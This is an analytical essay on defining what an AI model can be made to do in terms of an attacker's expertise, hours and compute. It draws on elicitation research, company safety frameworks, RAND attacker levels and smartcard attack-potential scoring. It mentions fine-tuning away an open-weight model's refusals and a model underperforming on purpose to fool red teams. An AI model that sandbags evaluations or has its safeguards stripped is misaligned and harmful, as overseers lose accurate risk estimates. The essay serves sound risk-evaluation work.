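# Measuring what an AI model can be made to do by the attacker's expertise and hours of work

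## What does it mean to say what a model can do for a given attacker?

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called its weights, that stays the same whoever runs it, but the performance people get from it varies a great deal. Developers and government institutes test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a pathogen or break into a computer network. The scores depend on how the testers word the instructions, what software they build around the model, and whether they train it further. Attackers can do the same work, and some can do more of it. Anyone who reports what a model "can do" is therefore assuming some amount of work by some kind of person, usually without saying so. They can make the assumption explicit by stating the person's expertise and the hours they have, for example a novice with a weekend or a team of specialists with a year.

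Researchers call this work elicitation, which the UK AI Security Institute describes as "part science, part craft". Its cheapest form is prompting, the choice of instructions. Scaffolding is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts (testers also call it a harness). Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data or tasks. It changes the weights and so makes a new file, but usually at a tiny fraction of what the original cost. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to download and alter. With a closed model, outsiders are mostly limited to prompting and scaffolding, unless they steal the weights or the developer sells fine-tuning as a service. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* adds a few more techniques, such as generating many answers and keeping the best, or having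 several copies of the model criticize one another.

### One model, several scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a model's score can depend on its harness. ARC Prize ran the same model in two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and its best score was 62.7%. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, and the best score rose to 99.9%. The higher-scoring run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. When the model was set to low reasoning effort, the gap was wider, with 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the other.

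Two months earlier OpenAI had found the same thing with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it describes the discovery in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Staff were puzzled by a low score, so they read through the model's attempts. They noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Turning on two settings fixed both problems and raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Changing a setting takes very little time, but finding out which one to change took people who knew how the model normally worked and thought to look. Their skill at getting more out of a model is modification skill, which is distinct from domain skill, or skill in the field where the harm would be done, such as biology or network intrusion.

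Some tests are less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), which also cites swings of nearly 48 points for a single model on a related test. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a study of three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks, found that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.3% of the variance in whether a run succeeded. The variance of a solved-or-failed outcome is at most 0.25, so the typical spread between scaffolds was under three percentage points. The scaffold did affect token use, and one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. The effect on success was probably small because all three scaffolds already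 gave the models the basics they needed for coding. Scaffolding matters most when the starting point is bad, which an evaluator can't always recognize.

Fine-tuning and scaffolding can both be cheap. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on hacking exercises written for high-school students. They tried five ways of improving the agent without outside help, with a budget of eight hours of computing on one H100, a data-center chip, at a total cost of less than 36 dollars. One was fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful attempts, which improved its results on exercises it had not seen. Another was having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure, which gave the largest gain. Within the budget, the success rate rose by more than 40% relative to a baseline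 of 0.58. However, the baseline allowed only one try, and rewriting after failure works only on a target that lets the attacker try again.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues had already reviewed such improvements in 2023, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same gain. For most of the improvements they surveyed, it would have taken more than five times the training compute, and for some more than twenty times.

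### Where to stop

If more work can always raise the score, evaluators need a reason to stop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define elicitation by an attacker's effort. The evaluator should find the score that is likely accessible with as much enhancement as "a motivated bad actor" would carry out. But there will always be another way to improve the score, so they see "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. As a cautious yardstick, they suggest putting in more "quality-weighted" effort than a threat actor would, though they call this likely too conservative and a poor use of effort for improving safety. They leave the right amount as an open question.

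The yardstick does at least compare effort with effort, but it specifies neither a unit of effort nor an attacker. Weighting effort by quality requires deciding how many hours of a novice's work equal one hour of an expert's, and Shah and colleagues propose no rate. Whether the yardstick is too conservative must also depend on the attacker, since a large developer can outwork a lone amateur in an afternoon, while outworking an intelligence service could occupy the developer's safety staff for a year.

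Josh Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, published by Redwood Research, distinguishes elicitation that addresses risk from human attackers, the subject here, from elicitation that addresses risk from the model itself. "Human-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or working with it. A red team (people who act as attackers to test a system) stands in for the adversary, and the limit holds if the team is more capable than the adversary, which Clymer treats as a comparison of labor and skills. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do by itself if something in real use unlocked behavior that the tests had not shown, for instance because the model underperformed on purpose. The developer then needs a stand-in for the model, a version built to behave as badly as the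 real one plausibly might.

Expertise and hours describe a human attacker, so a budget stated in those terms can only be used to bound what human attackers could get a model to do. That bound could still be wrong if the model underperformed on purpose, because the red team would score lower and might mistake the result for a limit on what attackers could achieve.

### Reachable capability

A definition can put the attacker's effort in and leave the question of how much is appropriate to whoever uses the result. Take a model and a task with a score. The model's reachable capability is the highest score that a person of skill *s*, with *h* hours and compute *k*, starting from what is available at date *t*, attains with probability at least *p*. Written out:

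R(*s*, *h*, *k*, *t*, *p*) = the largest *x* for which P(score ≥ *x*, given *s*, *h*, *k*, *t*) ≥ *p*

The modification budget limits the skill, hours and compute an attacker can use to make a model do something. The date determines where the work starts, and *p* is how reliably it has to succeed.

*Skill (s)* covers two quantities, modification skill and domain skill. The AI Security Institute makes the same distinction, noting that malicious actors differ in their ability to apply elicitation techniques and in their expertise in the subject. An engineer with no lab experience and a virologist who has never trained a model would get different things out of the same weights. Labels such as "novice" are shorthand for values of *s*.

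The unit of *hours (h)* is the skilled hour, which is one hour of active work by a person of a stated skill level. A training run left unattended overnight uses compute but adds no hours. For a team, *h* is the sum over its members, so it does not distinguish ten people working for a week from one person working for ten weeks.

*Compute (k)* is the computing power for changing the model and for running it afterwards. Wei and colleagues separate these into "adaptation-time" and "deployment-time" compute because an attacker can change the model once and use the result against many targets.

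*Date (t).* The attacker starts with every published method, downloadable tool and rentable model available on that date. Clymer points out that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community", and suggests repeating the evaluation as methods improve. Because methods improve, a figure for the capability an attacker can reach also needs a date.

The probability *p* is needed because without it, the highest score a novice can attain would be the score of the luckiest novice in the world. Some of the luck comes from the model. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that success could vary widely between repeated runs of an identical agent on an identical task, even with the model's random sampling switched off. Luck also depends on the person, since one engineer might check the memory settings on the first morning while another never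 thinks of it. Setting *p* at one half gives the median result for people with the given budget, and a lower *p* gives a higher score.

How low to set the threshold for the probability of success depends on how many attackers there are. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of reaching some score, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches it is 63%. Retries have a similar effect. An agent with a 20% chance of breaking a piece of encryption on each attempt has an 89% chance of breaking it at least once in ten attempts, provided it can keep trying on a copy. With the same success rate against a login page that locks the account after one failure, its chance stays at 20%. The task description therefore has to include how many tries the target allows.

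"Reachable" has a broader meaning here than some theorists give "elicitation." *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) reserves "elicitation" for training that makes already accessible behavior more reliable, and uses "creation" for training that expands what the model can reach at all. The distinction is useful to people who want to know what training does, but an attacker benefits equally from either, so both count toward reachable capability.

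### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Evaluators consider a model dangerous if it scores 50% or more on a test of network intrusion. They hold compute and date fixed, set the probability at one half, and vary only the attackers.

| Who does the work | Skilled hours | Reachable capability | Danger threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice | 10 | 20% | 50% |
| An engineer | 100 | 45% | 50% |
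| A team of specialists | 10,000 | 60% | 50% |

Whether the model is dangerous depends on who is using it. The novice's score is well below the threshold and the engineer's is five points below it, but the team's is above it. If the evaluators had employed only the engineer, they would have measured 45% and could truthfully have reported a score under the threshold. A reader who assumed that result held for every attacker would be wrong about the team. The elicitation gap is the difference between what evaluators measured and what others later get from the same model, which here is 15 points.

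The few measurements in the table also leave much unsettled. The crossing point lies somewhere between 100 and 10,000 hours. It would be at about 460 hours if the score rose by an equal amount for every tenfold increase in hours, but that assumes the specialists' greater skill added nothing, and skill and hours change together between these rows. The engineer's figure also isn't the right one for every purpose. It would be higher at a *p* of one in ten instead of one half, perhaps above 50%, and that would be the better number to use if a few dozen such engineers were interested in the target.

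### Why compute is not enough

Compute is much easier to measure than human effort, and rule-makers have set thresholds using compute alone. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties under the EU's AI Act only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. The rule spares ordinary fine-tuners the paperwork, as the Commission intends, but it would do almost nothing to limit danger. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically costs under 1% of the original training, so a modifier could greatly improve a model's abilities without coming near the one-third threshold.

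Lowering the fraction would help only partly, because a count of the final training run omits the work of finding out what to run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the compute used to build Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Of 8.34 million GPU-hours, 82.2% went to development, which included failed runs, searches for good settings and experiments with one ingredient changed, and the rest went to the final runs. The stages after initial training most resemble what a modifier does, and in each of them development took more than 91%. In preference tuning, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it took 97.1%, or about 33 GPU-hours of development for each one in the final run.

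These are a laboratory's figures, and an attacker with a narrow aim would need fewer experiments. They also cover only machine time, not the work of the researchers who decided what to try next and worked out why a run had failed. Similarly, the 36 dollars in the hacking study pays only for the chip, not for the months in which Wei and colleagues designed five methods, wrote the code and sorted 90 usable exercises into a practice set and a test set. Someone who downloads their code can now skip most of that labor, while someone starting from nothing in 2024 could not have, yet a budget of eight GPU-hours describes both people equally well. The definition distinguishes between them by recording failed runs in *k*, the researchers' time in *h*, and the existence of the code in *t*.

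### A labor budget in all but name

Evaluators were limiting labor before anyone stated the limits in hours. In guidelines from March 2024, METR set out to measure what a model can do with "moderate amounts of elicitation effort" without making the evaluator do all of that work. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, looks at how the model still fails, and sorts the failures into three kinds.

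"Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works on nearly any task. For example, the agent's code may cut off the end of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would remove. The evaluator fixes these failures or counts the run as a success. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries in good faith to fix them on a set of practice tasks, then counts any that remain in the final test as failures. "Tradeoffs" have an easy fix for the task at hand, but it may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but the same care would help on another task. The evaluator may either fix a tradeoff or make a reasonable attempt on the practice tasks and count any that remain as failures.

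METR describes spurious failures as unrelated to the model's underlying capability, but the signs it gives for recognizing them are mostly about how much labor a fix takes. A small amount of training data or a little work on the scaffold should be enough to remove a spurious failure. If the fault lies in the model's habits, an attentive person with no expertise in the field should be able to spot and correct it. In other words, the fix should require only a low *s* and a small *h*. The "real" category includes cases where the right tooling exists in principle but would be "labor-intensive to create or identify", and those are limits on the evaluator's time as much as on the model. Evaluators may also move on after addressing the five most important causes of failure, even if new ones keep turning up.

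A companion protocol comes closer to giving a number of hours. METR designed the evaluation for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month. The team has done enough if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the score. Five people working full time for a month would work about 800 hours in total, including the time spent running and scoring the tests.

Some failures are tradeoffs, meaning that a fix could make the model worse at other tasks. These are difficult to handle when measuring what an attacker can do. An evaluator who wants a fair general score has reason to leave them unpatched. But an attacker with one target does not care about other tasks, so patching them gives a better estimate of what that attacker could achieve.

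The line between "real" and "spurious" failures can also change over time. METR called its categories "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". One of its examples of a real failure was that agents on long tasks had difficulty compressing everything they had learned into the amount of text the model can read at once. By July 2026, OpenAI offered that compression as a setting, one of the two that its staff switched on for the puzzle games.

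## Who counts as a novice, a competent engineer or a well-resourced team?

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. For biological and chemical weapons, the frameworks mostly define these abilities as helping a certain kind of person do a certain kind of harm, so each definition includes a short description of an attacker. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the least skilled attacker is a "novice", meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "low to medium resourced actors".

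OpenAI and Anthropic each add a stronger attacker for weapons that do not exist yet. OpenAI calls this attacker "an expert" but does not define the term. Anthropic calls it a "well-resourced team" and gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs.

| Threshold | Domain skill | People | Money | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
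| OpenAI: known biological or chemical threats | Basic relevant background | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI: novel biological threats | "An expert" | Open | Open | Open |
| OpenAI: cyberattacks | No attacker named | Open | Open | Open |
| Anthropic: known weapons | Basic technical background | Individuals or small teams | Open | The product, or stolen weights |
| Anthropic: novel weapons | Recent PhDs | A team of unstated size | Millions of dollars | The product, or stolen or modified weights |
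| Google: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | Open | Open | "Low to medium", no figures | Released or stolen models |
| Google: cyberattacks | No attacker named | Open | Open | Released or stolen models |

The table has no columns for duration or modification skill because none of the thresholds specifies either. Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording, a biology graduate with a free weekend counts as the same attacker as one with two free years, who has about 250 times as many working hours.

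Anthropic and Google both mention modified weights, but neither describes the person who would modify them. Anthropic wants developers to argue that even well-staffed attackers are unlikely to cause a catastrophe with stolen or modified weights, and Google guards its weights partly because anyone who alters them may be able to remove the safeguards. Google comes closest to a description in a note on its thresholds for AI research, where it warns that others "may put significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities" than it puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research itself, where it does not expect anyone to work much harder than Google does. There are more specific attackers outside these thresholds. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it simulated an adversary who fine-tunes them, and the EU's code of practice asks developers to match the elicitation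 that realistic "misuse actors" could manage.

None of the three companies names a competent engineer as an attacker. They mention engineers only as a standard for judging the model. For example, OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a "highly performant mid-career research engineer" would. So the companies have considered how much modification skill a model could supply, but they don't specify in their thresholds how much an attacker might have.

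### How many novices, and compared with what?

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for known threats if it "enables" novices to create them. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this could mean 0.01% of novices or all of them. In terms of reachable capability, OpenAI has specified a skill level but not *p*, the probability of success. If a million people had the necessary background and all of them tried, 100 would succeed under the first reading and all million under the second. Far fewer would try, but the two readings would still differ by a factor of 10,000.

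The companies also choose different points of comparison. OpenAI asks how much the model adds to the tools available in 2021, and Google compares with a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares a non-expert who has the model with one who has only public tools. A fixed baseline year keeps the standard constant. If the baseline is whatever is public today, and that includes capable open-weight models, a new model may appear to add little even when novices using either the new model or the public ones are much more dangerous than novices were in 2021.

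OpenAI's most severe threshold for cyberattacks doesn't specify an attacker. A model reaches it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems "without human intervention", or by carrying out a new kind of attack "given only a high level desired goal". *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out this level for Astra, then an upcoming model. The threshold in effect sets the user's domain skill and hours close to zero. It doesn't do the same for the work of modifying the model, since the framework refers to a "tool-augmented" model and somebody has to build the tools. That might take an afternoon with published software or several months of specialist work, and OpenAI doesn't specify which. Later in August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)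 to develop the framework further, mainly to bring together its safeguards for training and release.

Anthropic's descriptions of attackers have become easier to test against. According to its list of past versions (Anthropic, 2026), it added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". It revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, and the July text describes a team by its money and training. An evaluator can hire recent PhD graduates to test a model, but not a state program.

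### RAND's five levels of operational capacity

Computer security has a more detailed scale of attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organization RAND, defines five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation. The table's last column is a rough conversion into hours, counting "several" as five, "years" as three and a working year as 2,000 hours.

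| Level | People | Duration | Budget | Approximate hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1, broadly capable in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | 40 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 200 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced security professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | 8,000 |
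| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, with experience in various relevant professions | A year | Up to $10 million | 200,000 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with skills years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | 6 million |

Nevo and colleagues also specify what attackers start with. An OC1 attacker has no infrastructure or access to the target, while OC5 attackers have infrastructure that a state has built up over decades. Even the person at OC1 is broadly capable in information security, so the scale has no level for the novices in the company frameworks.

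The levels describe attempts to steal model weights, and companies use them that way. Google judges that the actors who would gain the most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to pose as serious a threat to its weights as OC3 groups. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to withstand most OC4 operations. Google also uses RAND's security levels for models that speed up AI research, but notes that RAND did not design them for that case.

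The format would work just as well for modifying a model. Stating people, duration and budget together keeps readers from interpreting "well-resourced" however they like. Rating operations rather than organizations is also useful, because an intelligence agency may employ thousands of people and assign just one of them to a particular job for a week. Similarly, a modification budget concerns the effort that goes into one model.

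The contents of the scale carry over less well. It lists the skills of a burglar or a spy, such as network intrusion, human intelligence and physical operations, and a team with all of these might never have trained a model. A thief also has to gain access to the model, and defenders may notice the intrusion and shut it down. Someone modifying an open-weight model has access from the start and can work in private, test every change and go back to a saved copy when a change makes things worse, so the same number of hours probably gets them further.

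The budgets would need changing too. An OC1 budget is more than 27 times the cost of the computing in Wei and colleagues' hacking study, though it would not cover the work of designing the study. At higher levels, the budgets may be too small. The OC4 budget comes to $100,000 per person for the year, which would hardly cover specialists' salaries, let alone a large amount of compute.

### Modification skill and domain skill

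RAND's scale can treat skill as one quantity because a thief's domain skill is the same skill the theft requires. Getting dangerous help from a model takes a skill that is separate from the person's domain skill, as three cases illustrate.

A biologist who can't fine-tune a model uses it much as its developer supplies it, but she knows which questions to ask and can tell when an answer is wrong. If the model leaves out a step, she notices and asks again. But if her software silently cuts off the start of every long conversation, she may conclude that the model is bad at long problems.

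An engineer who knows no biology would find the fault in the software. He could also train away an open-weight model's refusals, give the model tools and have it make hundreds of attempts, but he would struggle to tell which attempts were good. Wei and colleagues could fine-tune their hacking agent on its own successes because each exercise contained a hidden string of text that proved the agent had solved it. With that feedback, an engineer can improve a model at a task he barely understands. A laboratory procedure provides no such feedback until somebody carries it out, and the engineer can't judge it on paper. He would need an expert, a good set of test questions or another model to do it for him.

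The third case is a novice using a model that someone else has modified. She has neither skill, but she benefits from the modifier's work by downloading a file. The modifier does that work once, however many novices use it. It counts under the date *t*, and only the novice's own hours count toward *h*.

The frameworks' novices could easily be in that position. Google may well be right that people with few resources could not steal its weights, but they would not have to if a criminal group stole the weights, modified them and passed them on. The security Google recommends is also meant to stop such groups. Open-weight models can be modified without any theft. To find out what novices can do, an evaluator therefore needs to give them the best modified model they could get. A developer that tests only its own unmodified product may underestimate them.

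These cases also suggest what the labels in a modification budget should mean. A novice has little of either skill. A competent engineer can fine-tune an open-weight model and repair a scaffold without help, but has no special knowledge of the field where the harm would occur. A well-resourced team has people with each skill, and the money and time for them to work together. The budget still has to state hours and compute separately, since a novice may have far more time than a team.

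### Why there is no single ranking of attackers

Because there are two kinds of skill, we can't always say which of two attackers is stronger. Each attacker has some modification skill *m*, domain skill *d*, hours *h* and compute *k*. One attacker dominates another if they have at least as much of all four and more of at least one. The dominant attacker can do at least as well on any task, since they can leave whatever they don't need unused.

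In this example, both skills are rated from 0 to 3, and everyone has the same hours and compute. The biologist has *m* = 0 and *d* = 3, and the engineer has *m* = 3 and *d* = 0. Both dominate a novice with 0 and 0, and a specialist with 3 and 3 dominates everyone else, but neither the biologist nor the engineer dominates the other. This is a partial order, meaning that some pairs can't be ranked.

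Whether the engineer or the biologist gets more out of a model depends on the task. In an invented example, the engineer gets the model to score 60% on a hacking exercise that signals success automatically, and the biologist gets it to score 40%. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, the biologist gets 55% and the engineer 35%. Averaging the two tests would give both people 47.5% and hide the fact that each is more dangerous at one of the tasks.

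RAND's five levels avoid the problem because team size, skill, time and money all increase or stay the same from one level to the next. That makes the scale easy to use, but many real attackers don't fit on it. One exceptional engineer with three months and $500,000 has more skill, time and money than the person at OC2, but may not be as capable as the ten professionals at OC3.

A red team's result puts an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve only if the team has at least as much of each relevant skill as the attacker and at least as many hours to apply it. If five engineers spend 200 hours on a model and fail to get dangerous biological help from it, that is good evidence about engineers with 200 hours or fewer, but weak evidence about what a biologist could do. Adding a biologist to the team can fix this, depending on how the hours are divided. A biologist and an engineer who each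 work 100 hours should do at least as well together as either would alone in 100 hours. If they split 100 hours evenly, the engineer works only 50, and the pair may do worse than an engineer working alone for all 100. Evaluators should therefore report a mixed team's hours for each kind of skill as well as the total.

### Physicists standing in for a state

Researchers used people with a stated background to represent an attacker long before there were AI models to test. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, set out to test whether a country without them could design one from public information. It hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no experience with weapons, and it gave them no access to secrets. Three physicists took part over the course of the project, which became known as the Nth Country Experiment,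 after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb.

According to the *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (1967), edited by W. J. Frank, the work took about three person-years, spread over roughly two and a half calendar years. Three person-years is around 6,000 hours. The laboratory's weapons experts judged the resulting design credible.

The Livermore experiment specifies domain skill, access to information and hours much more precisely than the phrase "a small country" does. It is also relevant to Anthropic's choice of recent PhDs to describe a well-resourced team. Anthropic is concerned about a model that could replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. In the experiment, people with good general training in physics managed without such specialists or AI when they had enough time. Whether a model removes a real barrier therefore depends partly on how much time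 the team would have to work without it. This may be less true in biology, where many of the difficulties arise in the laboratory and don't show up on paper.

A single team's success is weak evidence about *p*. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. The physicists could also describe a test they wanted and get the result from laboratory staff, and the count of person-years appears to omit this help. A real country would have had to run its own tests. It would also have had to obtain the materials and build the weapon, which the exercise did not include.

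### Novices in a laboratory

The research organization Active Site ran a much larger study with less experienced participants, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, and gave them eight weeks to attempt practical tasks chosen to represent laboratory work with viruses.

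Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest reduction) to 2.62 (a large increase).

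What these results mean depends on *p*. If *p* is one half, the full sequence was out of reach for novices in both groups, but if it is one in twenty, the sequence was within reach for both, because slightly more than 5% of each group completed it. Anyone who worries about a few successful novices among thousands should therefore care at least as much about the five people who succeeded without AI as about the small difference between the groups. The trial took place between June and August 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since then, so its results aren't an upper bound on what novices could do with current models.

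Active Site specified the skill of the people using the models and how much time they had, but it allotted no time for anyone to modify the models beforehand. The trial therefore measured what novices could do with the models they were given, but not how much more a modified model could help them. A trial could measure both by adding a third group of similar novices, who would also have eight weeks but would use a model that engineers and biologists had worked for, say, 500 hours to improve for laboratory work. Comparing the two AI groups would show how much those 500 hours of work helped novices.

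## How can an attacker's expertise be measured?

Once a modification budget specifies "a competent engineer", evaluators need a way to tell who qualifies. They can check people's credentials, test them, or see how well they carry out the attack itself.

### Credentials, tests and results

Evaluators can easily check credentials, such as degrees, job titles and years of experience, before any work begins. They can also use credentials to estimate how many potential attackers exist, since universities keep counts of biology graduates but there is no count of people who could grow a virus. OpenAI and Anthropic describe attackers mainly by background, and the EU's code of practice describes suitable evaluators partly by their qualifications.

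Credentials, however, are only a loose guide to performance. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015), a review of experiments on programmers, notes that length of experience is easy to measure but is at best one of several factors in proficiency, though it also cites research in which experience made a big difference to success rates. According to *A Systematic Review of Productivity Factors in Software Development* (2018), Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, who studied programmers at work, thought that neither years of experience nor salary had a significant effect on productivity. Credentials are probably an even worse guide to modification skill, because the field is so young. A doctorate in machine learning finished in 2015, for example, predates today's kind of language model.

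A test measures skill more directly, provided it resembles the work. Sackman, Erikson and Grant used one that didn't in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968). They gave nine trainees and twelve experienced programmers a written test of basic programming knowledge, and also had them write and debug real programs. The trainees' test scores agreed well with their grades in a programming class, but neither scores nor grades consistently predicted their debugging performance. Among the experienced programmers, test scores had no detectable relation to performance.

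These findings are tentative because there were so few participants, as Sackman and colleagues acknowledged. They suggested that general skill accounts for much of the difference between beginners, then splits into separate, specialized skills as people gain experience. If so, a general quiz on machine learning might distinguish novices from engineers, but ranking engineers would require practical tasks close to the work of modifying a model.

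Using results on the attack itself to define skill makes the argument circular. Suppose 40 engineers each spend 100 hours trying to bring a model up to a dangerous score, and 17 succeed. If the evaluators then call those 17 the experts, the claim that experts can do it in 100 hours is true by definition, and would be just as true if 3 or 39 had succeeded. Nobody could use the claim to predict who will succeed next time, which is the purpose of a budget. To calculate reachable capability, evaluators need a value for skill before they know the score.

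Evaluators can measure attackers' expertise by testing their skill on a separate task. Before a main trial with 40 engineers, for example, they might give each engineer 10 hours to get a small, harmless model to score as high as possible on a public coding test. They then divide the engineers into a stronger and a weaker half. If 12 of the stronger 20 and 5 of the weaker 20 reach a score defined as dangerous in the main trial, the evaluators can report that engineers above a stated mark on the screening task succeeded 60% of the time and the others 25%. Another laboratory can screen its own engineers and check those figures. If both halves had done equally well, the evaluators would have learned that the screening task was no use for this attack.

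The screening task should resemble the attack, since a task too different from it may predict as little as the written quiz did, but it should not be so similar that participants are rehearsing the attack. Evaluators also need separate tasks for modification skill and domain skill.

### Attack potential

The most developed scheme for grading attackers comes from security certification. Common Criteria is an international standard under which laboratories test the security of products and certification bodies issue certificates. Its evaluation manual, Common Criteria (2022), gives every successful attack a points score, called its attack potential, based on the effort it requires. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adapts the method to the chips in products such as passports. *Commission Implementing Regulation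 (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made this version applicable to certifications that begin after late December 2025.

ENISA defines expertise by what a person can do. A *layman* has no particular expertise. A *proficient* attacker has basic knowledge and can carry out an attack by following an existing procedure, adjusting settings only where the instructions explain how. An *expert* has deep knowledge and can build a newly published attack from a paper, adapt a complex attack to a new target, or devise a new one. Skill with equipment alone can also qualify someone as proficient, if they can run ordinary tools from the manual, or as an expert, if they can run tools that demand more than a manual teaches. The *multiple expert* level is for attacks that need experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. For other attacks that need several kinds of expertise, the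 highest level counts.

These definitions avoid much of the circularity because evaluators apply them to the attack rather than to a person's record. An evaluator asks whether someone could carry out the attack from written procedures, and another laboratory could check the answer by giving the procedures to a proficient person.

The smartcard scheme also divides an attack into two phases. Identification covers the effort of devising the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation covers the effort of repeating it on another card, and ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this by following the first attacker's step-by-step script. The general manual combines the two phases. Smartcard users wanted them separated because an attack that took a laboratory months to find may take very little effort to repeat once somebody publishes the script.

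| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Time: under a day | 1 | 3 |
| Time: under a week | 2 | 4 |
| Time: under a month | 3 | 6 |
| Time: over a month | 5 | 8 |
| Time: over four months, by extrapolation only | 6 | 10 |
| Expertise: layman | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise: proficient | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise: expert | 5 | 4 |
| Expertise: multiple expert | 7 | 6 |
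| Equipment: standard (up to €10,000) | 1 | 2 |
| Equipment: specialized (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | 4 |
| Equipment: bespoke (over €200,000) | 5 | 6 |

Attacks can also score points for inside knowledge of the product, the number of cards they use up, and special test samples. An attack that relies on public information and fewer than ten ordinary cards scores zero on all three.

Evaluators add the points for both phases. The total for the easiest successful attack determines the product's rating, which is the strongest class of attacker the product resists.

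| Total points | Product resists attackers with this potential |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

### One discovery, three ratings

Suppose an expert devises an attack in just under a month, using specialized equipment and public information. The identification phase scores 3 points for time, 5 for expertise and 3 for equipment, or 11 in total. The overall rating also depends on what the next attacker needs to repeat the attack.

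| How the next attacker repeats it | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Exploitation | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert needs equally long, with the same equipment | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 25 | Moderate |
| A layman follows written instructions within a day, with standard equipment | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 16 | Basic |
| The first attack revealed a master key shared by all cards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | No rating |

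Discovery is equally difficult in all three cases. In the second, good instructions remove the need for the expert, most of the month and the expensive equipment, and the product drops two bands. In the third, the script already contains a secret that opens every card, so exploitation earns no points under ENISA's rule.

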